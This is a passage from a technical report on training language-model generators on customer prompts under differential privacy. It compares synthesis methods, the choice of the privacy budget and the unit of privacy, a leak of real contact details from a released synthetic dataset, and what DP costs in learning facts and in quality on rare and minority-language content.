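The reward may also favour typical requests, because it averages similarity to all the documents. A text fairly close to all of them can score higher than one that closely matches a small group. This may be why private evolution matched the overall spread of the WildChat conversations better, even though individual DP-RFT texts were closer to the real ones. A firm that needs examples of rare problems should check for them separately.

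The method also needs a lot of documents. If each training step on WildChat scored 128 texts, the noise in the average similarity had a standard deviation of about 0.05 at ε = 1, compared with an average similarity of about 0.3. With 1,000 conversations, the noise would be about ten times as large and would exceed the average similarity. DP-RFT still improved on the untrained generator with only 725 meeting transcripts, but some of that gain may have come from the GPT-4o check, which doesn't use the private documents.

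Training took 40 GPU-hours, and generating 2,000 conversations took about one more. Private evolution took 100 GPU-hours to produce the same number because it generated new candidates in each of its ten rounds.

### Generating text from noisy averages

In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*, Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) add noise before generating any synthetic text. The firm computes an embedding of each private document and groups similar ones with a differentially private clustering algorithm, which returns a noisy average embedding for each group. The privacy guarantee covers these averages, which are the only information derived from the private documents that leaves the firm.

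A diffusion language model then turns each average into text. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them all in, rather than writing from left to right, then blanks out the weakest words and refills them. At each step, Pang and colleagues choose the version whose embedding is closest to the noisy average, and keep the words that contribute most to the match. A firm needs an open model because this method requires control over sampling, but it doesn't need to train the model.

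At ε = 1, a small model trained on 2,000 synthetic PubMed abstracts from this method predicted 32.7% of next words correctly, compared with 34.6% for one trained on the real abstracts. Accuracy was 25.5% with DP fine-tuning of the same diffusion model and 22.2% with private evolution. This comparison puts private evolution at a disadvantage because it works best with a strong conventional model. Xie and colleagues used it with GPT-3.5 and reached 32.4% on essentially the same test, and 31.9% before any voting.

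The abstracts are also older than the diffusion models, so they may have been in the models' training data. Pang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on newer reviews of machine-learning papers. Guided diffusion clearly beat private evolution with both diffusion models. It beat DP fine-tuning with one and scored about the same with the other. Guided diffusion took about 22 GPU-hours to produce 2,000 reviews, while four rounds of private evolution with the same model took 98.

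### Rewriting private seeds

Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, start from individual real texts, which makes their method look most like the ordinary use of seed prompts:

1. A program masks PII in each seed that matches fixed patterns.
2. A summarising model writes several shorter versions of the seed, and the program keeps five that match its meaning and mood.
3. The program scores how similar each version is to the seed, adds noise to the scores and picks the highest.
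4. A language model expands the chosen version into a full text and then rewrites it.
5. Filters remove the texts that are most similar to the seeds and those that a small model trained on the earlier variants finds easiest to predict. The program then masks PII again.

The DP guarantee covers only the choice in the third step. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.8, while the scores lie between 0 and 1, so the program picks one of the five versions almost at random. All five describe the same person, so if each mentions Holt's dialysis, the chosen version reveals it regardless of the noise. The filters also compare the results with the real seeds again, without noise. Unlike in private evolution, an ε of 1 here doesn't limit what the finished text can reveal about Holt.

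The summarising model can run on the firm's machines, but if the firm uses an outside API for the fourth step, the provider receives a masked summary of one customer's text.

Ma and Rajtmajer tested the method on 8,948 Reddit posts about financial hardship. They ran a PII detector on 1,000 synthetic posts from each of several models, and it flagged at least one item in 0.5% to 1.2% of them. They rightly don't treat every flagged item as a leak, because it may be a harmless string, an invention or a phantom disclosure. To count leaks, they would have had to compare the seeds with held-out posts. They also measured these rates without any noise in the third step, so they aren't evidence that the DP mechanism works.

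Synthetic text with a low PII rate can also contain serious disclosures. In one published example, the synthetic version of a homeless person's post kept the family relationships, a child's diagnosis and how far behind the family was on payments, none of which the detector counts as PII.

The membership inference results look better, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54 on posts written by Phi-4, one of the models. But these attacks pick out texts that a trained model predicts unusually well, and the filters remove texts by much the same criterion. The results are therefore weak evidence that the posts would resist other attacks, such as matching by meaning, which worked well against ordinary rewriting.

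The method also gave worse results than private evolution when both used noise. At ε = 1, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, models trained on the Reddit posts it generated predicted 24.6% of next words correctly, compared with 32.3% for private evolution. With Phi-4, the figures were 32.5% and 34.5%. The method was 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as private evolution.

### Choosing a method

The table includes DP fine-tuning for comparison. The studies used different data and models, so scores can't be compared across rows.

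| Method | Real prompts needed | Model access | Reported cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private evolution | Probably a few thousand; fewer for a small set of texts | API | 27–139 GPU-hours for 100,000 short reviews | Good if the model already knows the field |
| Private inference | About 250 for every few short texts | Scores for all tokens, so usually an open model | No training, but about 250 predictions per token | Useful as examples in a prompt; below DP fine-tuning for training |
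| DP-RFT | Thousands; 725 in the smallest test | Weights of a small model | 41 GPU-hours for 2,000 conversations | 45.0% on chats at ε = 1, against 43.5% for private evolution |
| Guided diffusion | Unclear; one test used 75,316 | Open diffusion model, no training | 22 GPU-hours for 2,000 reviews | 32.7% on PubMed at ε = 1, against 34.6% for real text |
| Private Seeds | One per synthetic text | API | 1.2–1.4 times as fast as private evolution | Below private evolution at ε = 1, and ε doesn't cover the text |
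| DP fine-tuning | Tens of thousands | Weights | 1,771 GPU-hours for 100,000 short reviews | Usually the best with enough data |

For a firm with a few thousand prompts about a familiar subject, private evolution is probably the best choice. It works with the strongest available models, and the provider never sees a customer's words. If the subject is unfamiliar to those models, DP-RFT is more promising because it changes the generator. However, results on news articles are mixed, so a small trial is worth running first.

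A firm that objects only to the cost of DP fine-tuning can train a smaller generator instead, as Tan and colleagues did with their 140-million-parameter model. That still means training on customer text, so it wouldn't suit a firm that has promised not to.

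## Setting the privacy budget and whom it protects

A firm that uses differential privacy has to choose ε, often called the privacy budget. It can't judge whether a value such as 2.91 is small enough until it has decided what counts as one record and how often it will use the same customers' prompts.

### From ε to odds

Suppose Maren Holt's manager thinks there is an even chance that the rota company trained its generator on her prompt, then studies the synthetic instructions. If p is the manager's certainty beforehand and p′ the certainty afterwards, differential privacy limits the change in the odds. Ignoring δ,

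$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At ε = 1, even odds can rise to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. The table gives the highest possible probability for other values of ε, including the 2.91 and 5.98 that Yu and colleagues reported.

| ε | Attacker starts at 50% | Attacker starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2.91 | 95% | 16% |
| 5.98 | 99.7% | 80% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

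The same factor limits what the dataset can contain. Suppose that without Holt's prompt, the synthetic data would have a one in a million chance of describing a night pharmacist on dialysis at an island hospital. Her prompt could raise that chance to at most about 1 in 54,000 at ε = 2.91, or 1 in 2,500 at ε = 5.98.

The percentages in the table apply to the most revealing result that training could produce, and most results reveal much less. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) therefore argues that a single pair of ε and δ describes DP-SGD poorly. It prefers a measure called μ, which treats the attacker's task as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. Fitting this model to Yu and colleagues' figures gives a μ of roughly 0.6 at ε = 2.91 and 1.2 at ε = 5.98. If half the candidate prompts were in the training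 data and an attacker had to guess whether each one was, the best possible attack would be right about 62% of the time at the lower ε and 72% at the higher.

The δ in the guarantee allows for rare results that break the ε limit. In principle, a program could meet the definition while publishing each prompt in full with probability δ. With 180,000 prompts and a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁷, as in Yu and colleagues' training, such a program would publish at least one prompt in about 9% of runs. DP-SGD doesn't fail like this, because it always adds noise. Its δ is chosen when ε is calculated, and a smaller δ gives a larger ε for the same training.

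### The dispute over large values of ε

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023). Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They are less sure about larger values. Many real systems have used an ε between 1 and 20, but experiments have shown that values near the top of that range don't always protect people. NIST published the final version in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

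Ponomareva and colleagues are more permissive. They call an ε of up to 1 strong and up to 10 reasonable, and consider the guarantee meaningless on its own above 10. These tiers assume that the guarantee covers everything a person contributed, so an ε of 2.91 per prompt counts as reasonable only for people who wrote a single prompt.

People who trust only a small ε can cite the last row of the table, where ε = 10 allows an attacker to go from 1% certainty to 99.6%. Any protection beyond that limit depends on nobody finding a good enough attack. Mitchell and colleagues' new canaries exposed leakage that older ones had missed, so an audit that finds no leakage can quickly go out of date.

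However, the audit of DP-SGD data at ε = 10 found no excess matches with seed records. Ponomareva and colleagues call this level "formally almost vacuous" but think it may still protect people well in practice. The proof assumes an attacker who knows every other record and has every intermediate version of the generator, and someone who has only the synthetic text is much weaker. The proof also leaves out some of the randomness in training.

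Both arguments are sound, and the choice between them depends partly on whether the firm can withdraw the data. If the synthetic instructions stay in-house, the firm can use a larger ε, rely on audits, and delete the data if a better attack appears. It can't recall a dataset it has published or a model whose weights others have downloaded, so it has much more reason to want an ε near 1 in those cases.

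### What a prompt-level guarantee gives one person

Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many ways. They suggest writing down two possibilities that an attacker would like to tell apart, then checking whether the unit covers the difference. If an attacker wants to know whether Holt never mentioned dialysis or mentioned it in five prompts, a guarantee for single prompts doesn't cover the difference.

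Converting such a guarantee into one for all five prompts shows how quickly it weakens. Removing the prompts one at a time takes five steps. Each step can change the probability of a result by a factor of e^2.91, or about 18.4, and adds another allowance of δ. The factors multiply, and the later ones also enlarge the earlier allowances. With δ at 5 × 10⁻⁷, the guarantee for the whole group is

$$\varepsilon_5=5\times2.91=14.55,\qquad \delta_5=\delta\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}+e^{2\varepsilon}+e^{3\varepsilon}+e^{4\varepsilon})\approx0.06 .$$

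A simpler and looser version replaces all five terms in the brackets with the largest, which gives a δ of about 0.28. Neither version guarantees much privacy, because Holt's prompts could make a result two million times as likely, plus a further 6 percentage points under the tighter version or 28 under the looser one.

This conversion works for any DP method, but tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Under the bell-curve approximation, going from one prompt to all five of Holt's raises μ from about 0.6 to 3.1. The best attack could then tell whether the company had used the prompts about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for one prompt.

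People who contribute more text are also more exposed in practice. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes attacks that test whether a model was fine-tuned on a particular person's text. The attacker needs only a few samples of that person's writing, which need not be the ones used in training. The attacks worked best on people who had contributed a lot of text and on those whose writing was unlike other people's.

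### Training with a guarantee for each person

A firm can protect each person in two ways. It can keep at most k prompts from each person and add enough noise to hide all k. If k is 1, the guarantee for each prompt also covers the person who wrote it. Or it can sample people instead of prompts for each training batch, average the gradients of each person's prompts, and clip that average. Each person then has the same maximum influence, however much they wrote.

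Chua and colleagues tried both on about 240,000 emails from the Enron archive, using a small GPT-2 model and treating each sender as one unit. Half the senders had written no more than two emails, but one had written 5,049. The table shows the model's perplexity (lower is better) when they capped the number of emails per sender.

| Emails kept per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
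| 2 | 35.7 | 32.0 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

A higher cap gives the model more text but requires more noise, so a cap of five emails per sender worked best at the two stricter settings. Keeping each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than choosing at random. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles et al., 2024) found that drawing batches of people works significantly better than capping when the firm needs strong privacy or has a lot of computing power.

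A cap is easier to implement because the firm applies it before training and can then use ordinary DP software. It would also work for private evolution, where someone with five prompts would otherwise get five votes. Drawing batches of people requires changes to the training program, and according to Ponomareva and colleagues, none of the well-known DP libraries offers them.

With either method, the firm has to keep an account identifier with every prompt until training. Because the guarantee applies to accounts rather than people, someone with two accounts gets a weaker guarantee, with roughly twice the stated ε, and people who share a login are protected together as if they were one person.

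People who appear in other users' prompts are harder to protect. If an employee asks about a colleague's disciplinary hearing, a privacy guarantee for each account covers the employee, but it protects the colleague less well if six managers also mention him in their prompts. Some algorithms count a text towards the privacy limit of everyone connected with it. They work well for emails, which list their senders and recipients. To use them on support prompts, the firm would first have to recognise that "my deputy" and "Tom in accounts" are the same man, and differential privacy was supposed to make that sort of detection unnecessary.

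### Training with a guarantee for each customer

Protecting the furniture maker's 300 prompts about its factory closure would require a guarantee for the whole company. Converting an ε of 2.91 per prompt gives a company-level ε of 873, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. If 12 managers wrote those prompts, even an ε of 2.91 per person becomes 34.9 for the group.

A supplier could cap and clip by company instead of by person, but it would need tens of thousands of companies to meet Ponomareva and colleagues' minimum for DP fine-tuning. Few suppliers have that many business customers, though they may have that many users. A supplier with a few hundred business customers might still be able to produce a noisy count of the topics they raise, since counting needs far less data than training a generator.

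If all the prompts come from one customer, a customer-level guarantee is useless at any small ε. The generator would have to behave almost as if that customer had supplied nothing, so it could learn very little from the prompts. The supplier can still protect individual employees from their colleagues.

### Real contact details in a dataset released at ε = 8

Gretel, a company that sells tools for making synthetic data, released 1,034 synthetic financial documents with a stated ε of 8. It had fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on 14,306 company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2023 and 2024.

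Priyanshu and Maurya, two graduate students, examined an early version of the dataset overnight on their own computers. In *Breaching Privacy in Real-World Synthetic Data*, they report more than 100 possible names, more than 20 phone numbers and several email addresses. In several cases, they confirmed that a name, a phone number and an email address belonged to the same real person. In a 2025 conference talk, *When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs*, they gave the unit of privacy as one document. Gretel has since updated the dataset's description.

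Chance could explain some of the names, particularly since the program that found most of them also flagged false positives, but not plausibly the confirmed sets of three. A model can guess an email address from a name and a company's web address, but it would rarely guess the right phone number as well.

Repetition across filings is a much better explanation. A listed US company normally files three quarterly reports and one annual report a year, so a contact named in all of them would appear in eight documents over two years. Extending the guarantee to cover all eight gives an ε of 64. The generator could therefore have learned a real person's phone number even if the training met its stated guarantee.

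The base model may also have memorised the details before fine-tuning. SEC filings are public and companies often keep the same contacts for years, so these people's details could have been in Phi-3-mini's pretraining data. Gretel's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning. The implementation could also be faulty, though nothing in the published evidence suggests that it is.

If the privacy guarantee was correct, copying from a single filing is the least likely explanation for a name and number appearing together in the output. At ε = 8, one document can multiply the chance of a particular pair appearing by about 3,000. Without that document, the chance is tiny unless the model already knows the pair or has learned it from other filings.

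Priyanshu and Maurya reported no test to separate these explanations, and they couldn't compare the output with the training documents because Gretel hadn't disclosed which companies' filings it used. Gretel could have settled most of the question by sampling from Phi-3-mini before fine-tuning it, counting how many filings contained each leaked detail, and searching the output for contacts from held-out filings.

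One of the published examples is also weaker than it looks. The synthetic text refers to a borrower as "the Company" but includes the web address of Aptiv, a car-parts maker. Priyanshu and Maurya searched Aptiv's website for a phrase about lenders and an administrative agent, and found a match. The match adds little, because the web address had already identified the company and such phrases are standard in credit agreements.

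The case therefore shows how little a per-document guarantee protects a person who appears in many documents, not that differential privacy failed. The harm was probably small because these were business contacts from public filings. A support firm's logs similarly repeat a customer's phone number at the bottom of every message, but those numbers aren't public.

### Using the same customers' prompts every month

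Privacy losses add up across releases. If the rota company trains a new generator on the same prompts each month, with an ε of 2.91 each time, simple addition gives a total of 34.9 after a year. The bell-curve approximation gives a tighter figure of about 12 at the same δ. Both are much higher than the 2.91 that the company might put on its website.

The company could train only on new prompts each month. The ε for any one prompt would then stay at 2.91, but Holt would still lose privacy every month she writes. Near and Darais warn that a monthly limit protects what someone does in a single month but not what they do every month. Dialysis continues for years, so a monthly guarantee suits Holt particularly badly.

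A service that publishes new data indefinitely has to limit its privacy guarantee to a period of time, which leaves no upper limit on the total privacy each user can lose. Some companies accept this. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* gives the example of a LinkedIn data service that protects each user's activity one month at a time.

The rota company can use less of its privacy budget by continuing to sample from last month's generator and training again only when customers' questions have changed. It can also set a total budget for the year and divide it among the releases. Keeping the total for 12 releases at 2.91 would require about three times as much noise in each training run. Deleting old prompts prevents further privacy losses but doesn't undo earlier ones.

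### Tuning and software faults

Trial runs also use up the privacy budget. If the company trains 20 generators with different settings and releases text only from the best, adding up the ε of 2.91 from each run gives a total of 58.2. This upper bound is pessimistic, but reporting only the 2.91 from a single run would be wrong. Choosing the best generator by comparing them with real prompts without adding noise would break the privacy guarantee, but tuning on public prompts adds no privacy loss.

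Ponomareva and colleagues add that two training runs with the same ε can leak noticeably different amounts, depending on the batch size, learning rate and number of steps. The company should therefore audit its final settings.

Near and Darais describe software faults that weaken the guarantee and are less obvious than shuffled batches and packed prompts. Computers store large numbers with gaps between them, so a small amount of noise added to a very large number can be lost to rounding. If outsiders can run queries on the private data, the time a query takes or an error message can reveal whether a particular person is in the data. Near and Darais strongly recommend well-tested libraries over a firm's own code, though these libraries don't protect the original logs from theft.

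### What to put in a privacy statement

A company that reports only "ε = 2.91" leaves out most of what a reader needs. Near and Darais show how misleading the number can be with a single guarantee that they express in two ways. It has an ε of 1.45 if δ is 10⁻² and 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰, though the protection is identical. They advise giving the original parameters as well, so that others can do the conversion with a δ of their choice. For a generator trained with DP-SGD, a useful statement would cover:

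- **The unit.** The company should state whether ε applies to a prompt, an account or a customer, and give any cap on prompts per account.
- **The comparison.** Most guarantees compare the data with and without one record. Some compare it with one record replaced by another, which makes the same ε about twice as strong.
- **The parameters.** These are ε, δ and the noise multiplier, with the sampling method, the batch size and the number of steps. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* makes a good case for adding μ.
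- **The period.** The total should include every release and trial run that used the same people's prompts.
- **The exclusions.** These include steps that used real prompts without noise, such as removing duplicates, and anything the base model learned earlier.
- **The audit.** The company should describe the attacks it tried and the text it tested, since a reader can't judge a large ε without them.

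NIST warns that a software vendor may promise that nobody will be able to re-identify an individual. No value of ε supports that promise.

Most customers won't know what ε means, so the company also needs a version in ordinary language. With invented figures, it might read:

In 2026 the company trained its generator once, on no more than five messages from each account. One account's messages can raise the probability that any detail appears in the synthetic data to at most 55 times what it would have been without them, plus one in a million. This limit does not protect facts that many users mention, or people whom other users write about.

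The factor of 55 corresponds to an ε of 4, and the allowance to a δ of 10⁻⁶.

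## What privacy protection costs in alignment quality

How much a strong privacy guarantee reduces a model's quality depends on what the firm wants the model to learn. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, which compared models' answers to ordinary requests, a model trained on private synthetic prompts won almost as many comparisons as one trained on real prompts. In June 2026, a group from Google and several universities tested whether private synthetic text can also teach a model new facts, and found that it conveyed very few.

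### A test with facts that no model knows

Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, argue that earlier tests make DP synthetic text look more useful than it is. Many of them use tasks that a modern model can do without further training, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Others reward text for having the right style. Often a strong model also writes the text for a much weaker one, which may improve simply because it has a better teacher. Their own test avoids these problems:

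1. They assemble about 200,000 records containing facts that the base model can't know, and write questions about those facts.
2. They fine-tune the model on the records, with or without DP, and sample synthetic records from it.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same base model on the synthetic records.
4. The copy answers the questions without seeing any records.

Liu and colleagues did this with two collections. One describes invented creatures called Geminon, and a typical question is what type of creature Boreling is. The other consists of news articles from after the model's training cutoff, with questions such as who the match referee was at a particular cricket match. The answer to each main question appears in about 200 creature records or at least 200 news articles. They chose repeated facts because DP should hide what is in a single record but needn't hide what hundreds of records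 have in common. They plan to release new collections every quarter, so that later models can't have learned the answers in pretraining.

The table shows how many questions Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Training text | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 3.8% | 25.9% |
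| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 2.9% | 19.6% |
| Real, trained directly with DP, ε = 100 | 4.3% | 27.5% |
| Real, trained directly with DP, ε = 10 | 2.5% | 21.3% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its main text gives different figures for the private synthetic text, 3.9% to 13.7% for the creatures and 5.8% to 20.6% for the news. Both sets lead to the same conclusion.

Without differential privacy (DP), training on synthetic records improved the model nearly as much as training on real ones. On the news data, synthetic records raised its score by 51 points without DP, compared with about 6 points at ε = 10. Even ε = 100, which is far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, removed most of the benefit. Training directly on the real records with DP gave similar results, so most of the loss must come from the private training and not from generating synthetic text.

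Liu and colleagues suspect that gradient clipping is responsible, because rare names and numbers produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most, but they didn't test this. The batch size may also matter. With 200 mentions of a fact among 200,000 records and batches of 512, fewer than one batch in ten would contain two of those mentions, and DP noise is designed to hide a single record.

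Private evolution did no better. At ε = 10, a one-billion-parameter model trained on its output correctly answered 0.2% of the questions about creatures and 9.2% of those about the news, compared with 1.0% and 9.6% before training. The method uses the real records to select among a generator's candidates, but the generator lacked the facts, so there were no accurate candidates to select. One of the resulting news articles gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Swansea, Wales. A stronger generator would write better articles but would still lack the facts about Boreling.

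The private synthetic text still looked much like the original, so a firm that checked only the MAUVE similarity score would have missed the drop in accuracy. For the creatures, MAUVE fell only from 0.83 without privacy protection to 0.73 at ε = 10, while the share of correct answers fell from 92.5% to 2.9%.

The test used small models and measured factual recall, so it doesn't show that DP makes a model worse at following instructions. It is still strong evidence against relying on DP synthetic text to transfer knowledge. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, which recommends DP fine-tuning, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

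### What this means for a customer's own facts

If a medical supplier wants its model to learn that error E47 on an infusion pump means a blocked filter, the number of customers who mention this makes a large difference. On the 54 news questions whose answers appeared in at least 800 articles, the model trained on synthetic text at ε = 10 scored 40.7%, compared with 16.7% for the untrained model and 94.4% for the model trained on synthetic text without privacy protection. A smaller firm would probably need about as many mentions, because the noise doesn't shrink with the dataset, but most firms won't have 800 customers asking about the same error code.

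The supplier can teach the model about E47 from its service manual instead of customers' prompts. The manual contains no customer data, so it doesn't need DP. Customers' prompts are more useful for showing how people describe the problem, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that DP preserves that kind of information fairly well.

Facts that appear only once are hard to teach even without privacy protection, so adding DP lowers accuracy on them only slightly in absolute terms. On questions about creature facts found in a single record, the four-billion-parameter model scored 5.0% after training on the real records and 0.8% after training on DP synthetic ones.

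### Why rare requests disappear

DP has to suppress rare content, because content that depends on a few people's prompts would reveal something about those people. Suppose three customers make the same unusual request, which the generator would otherwise write once in a million samples. At ε = 1 per prompt, ignoring δ, their three prompts can raise that rate by a factor of at most e³, to about one in 50,000, so a dataset of 10,000 synthetic prompts would probably not contain the request. The generator can still write rare requests that it learned about in pretraining, but it can't learn from the customers' prompts which of those requests matter.

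Some methods exclude rare content even more strictly. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text as infrequent if fewer than a set number of texts have a similar meaning. Its method aims to keep the probability of producing anything close to an infrequent text small. This would help Maren Holt, because it also covers phantom disclosures, which DP allows. But it would also leave out unusual requests that contain nothing private.

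Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, measured how DP fine-tuning affects text from five open models. At ε = 1, the synthetic texts were 43% to 83% shorter than those generated without DP. They were also less grammatical and less varied. (The paper gives the smallest drop in length as 77%, but the average fell from 145 tokens to 82, a 43% drop.)

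Çano and Habernal then trained classifiers on the synthetic texts. Accuracy in identifying a cause of death from an interview was 84–87% at ε = 1, compared with 87–88% without DP. Accuracy in sorting book summaries into 227 genres fell much further, from 31–40% without DP to 9–10% at ε = 1. The full collection has 16,559 summaries, or about 73 per genre, so most genres had few examples to learn from. The shorter texts probably also explain part of the drop.

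### Minority languages and rare safety cases

Research on data other than synthetic customer prompts suggests that smaller groups often lose more under DP. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, attributes the unequal losses to clipping, imbalance in the data and differences in the features that distinguish each group. However, *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that under-represented groups in generated images sometimes, but not always, deteriorated more than others. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) concludes that a model can be private, accurate and fair across languages, though such a model is hard to train.

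Training a separate generator for each language could make things worse. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that modelling groups separately in tabular data generally reduced the disparity between them, but put the smaller group at a disadvantage under strict DP. DP noise affects a small group more because there is less data to outweigh it.

Smaller groups also tend to need more protection. In an image experiment, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a lower bound on ε of 1.145 for a canary from a minority group and 0.043 for one from the majority. A defence that filtered out exposed examples removed more examples from the minority groups, and the model became less accurate for those groups.

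Losing minority languages can also make a model less safe. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models produced more unsafe content and followed instructions less well in languages with little training data. Yu and colleagues used only English conversations, so their results can't show how well other languages are preserved.

A firm can restore a language's share of the synthetic data by counting the prompts in that language, adding noise to the count, and asking the generator for that many. With 180 Welsh prompts, noise of 10 would change the Welsh share only slightly. This works only if the generator already writes good Welsh, and the count contains no information about what Welsh speakers ask.

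Rare safety cases need a different solution. Suppose two customers have told the medical supplier that a pump is overdosing a patient. The supplier wants its model to direct them to emergency help instead of opening a support ticket, but DP will probably remove both requests. A nurse could instead write 50 similar prompts from the pump's safety manual. She shouldn't read the customer logs first, because her prompts would then depend on private data and the DP guarantee wouldn't cover them.

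### A customer with only 2,000 prompts

Suppose the rota company wants to customise a model for a hospital group that has 2,000 prompts. If it copies Yu and colleagues' second stage, with 1,000 clusters and noise of 10, the average cluster gets two votes. After noise is added, an empty cluster would have a higher count than a cluster with two votes 44% of the time, so the counts would be nearly useless. With 20 clusters, the average would be 100 votes, and the noise would typically change each count by about 10%.

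For N prompts, K clusters and noise with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error as a share of the average count is

$$\text{relative error}\approx\frac{\sigma K}{N}.$$

With noise of 10, the company can have one cluster for every 100 prompts if it accepts an error of 10%. At this noise level, the counts have an ε of about 0.54 whether the company uses that many clusters or 1,000, because each prompt still casts one vote. To get the same accuracy with 1,000 clusters, the company would have to reduce the noise to 0.2, which would raise ε to about 36.

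The company therefore has to choose between detail and privacy. Twenty clusters might include one for absences, but Holt's question about hiding the reason for an absence would be grouped with all the others on that topic. Protecting each person instead of each prompt leaves even less detail. If 400 employees wrote five prompts each and the company keeps one from each person, it has 400 votes, enough for only four clusters, perhaps shift swaps, absences, pay and everything else.

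Two thousand prompts are also too few for DP fine-tuning. The company could instead ask a general model to write prompts on each topic and use the noisy counts to set the proportion of prompts for each. It should take the topics from public material, such as its own help pages, because clustering the real prompts without noise would use private data again. If the counts are close to what the company would have guessed, it has gained little from using the real prompts.

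### Using seeds that don't come from customers

A firm can avoid the privacy problem by using public prompts, writing its own or generating them with a general model. The handwritten seeds in *Self-Instruct* worked well on a general benchmark, but models trained on FLAN's public instructions handled real requests much worse than models trained on Yu and colleagues' private prompts. Public collections of real chats would probably work better than FLAN.

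Paid writers also phrase things differently from customers. Ponomareva and colleagues expect contractors' spoken commands to an assistant to be "more homogeneous, well articulated and self-censored" than those of real users. A contractor asked to complain about a broken pump may write a clear paragraph, while a clinic manager with a patient waiting may send six words and a wrong model number.

Without real prompts, a firm also can't easily tell how realistic its substitutes are. It could ask a few hundred customers for permission to use their prompts as a test set. This would be enough to compare two models, though customers who agree may ask less sensitive questions than those who refuse.

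### Preference training with differential privacy

A firm that wants to learn from ratings of real conversations could apply DP-SGD to preference training. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and a public set of 161,000 rated dialogues. They measured how often training made the model favour the answer that people preferred, where guessing would score 50%. At ε = 16, the model scored 55%, compared with 64% without privacy protection, and training took six times as long.

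This result may understate what DP-SGD can do. Jiang and colleagues report using the same learning rate and a batch size of 64 in all their experiments, and DP training usually needs much larger batches. They varied the clipping threshold, but that didn't help.

PrivDPO protects only the choice between two answers. Reversing someone's choice changes the gradient along a single known direction, so the method adds randomness only along that direction. At ε = 1, it steps towards the preferred answer with a probability of 73%, and that step is at least 58% larger than usual. Otherwise, it steps away from the preferred answer. The step sizes are set so that the average update matches ordinary training, and the errors largely cancel out over a batch.

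The Qwen model scored 63.6% with PrivDPO at ε = 1, compared with 64.8% with ordinary preference training. At ε = 0.5, its score fell to 59.4%, although a GPT-4.1 judge still preferred its answers in 48.7% of comparisons with the non-private model. The method also worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

PrivDPO wouldn't protect Holt if she rated a real conversation, because it assumes the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers. It is much better suited to annotators who rate answers to DP synthetic prompts, which already have their own guarantee. PrivDPO then adds protection for the annotators' opinions.

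Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, report a more optimistic result for DP training on whole examples. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged a reward of 1.88 at ε = 3, compared with 1.87 without privacy. But at ε = 1 it scored 1.49, below the 1.60 it scored at ε = 0, where it should learn nothing from the data. The paper also describes its privacy calculation in two inconsistent ways. These problems make its results weak evidence that private preference training preserves alignment quality.

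### Looking up private facts

Retrieval keeps private facts out of the model's weights. The system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and puts them in the model's context. With access controls, it searches only the documents that the user may read. The furniture maker's managers could then get answers about the factory closure, while factory workers using the same model could not. Deleting a document also removes its facts from future answers, whereas removing facts from a trained model's weights is much harder.

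Retrieval suits exact facts that appear only once, which models learn poorly from training. It does little to teach the model how to handle an upset customer, so a firm may still want alignment training for that. The access controls must be correct, since one wrongly shared folder could expose the closure. The firm should also keep conversations that use retrieval out of its seed prompts, because the model's answers will contain the private facts it retrieved.

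If users aren't allowed to read the original documents, the firm can add DP to retrieval. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) compares systems that use up privacy budget on every question with one that searches a synthetic database. The database has a total ε of 10 however many questions people ask, whereas an ε of 10 per question would, by simple addition, reach 1,000 after 100 questions. A DP database will still tend to omit rare facts, so people who need those facts will need access to the originals.

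### Matching the option to the situation

| Situation | Option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of prompts from many people, and the aim is better answers to ordinary requests | Generator trained with DP | Private synthetic prompts came close to real ones in win rates |
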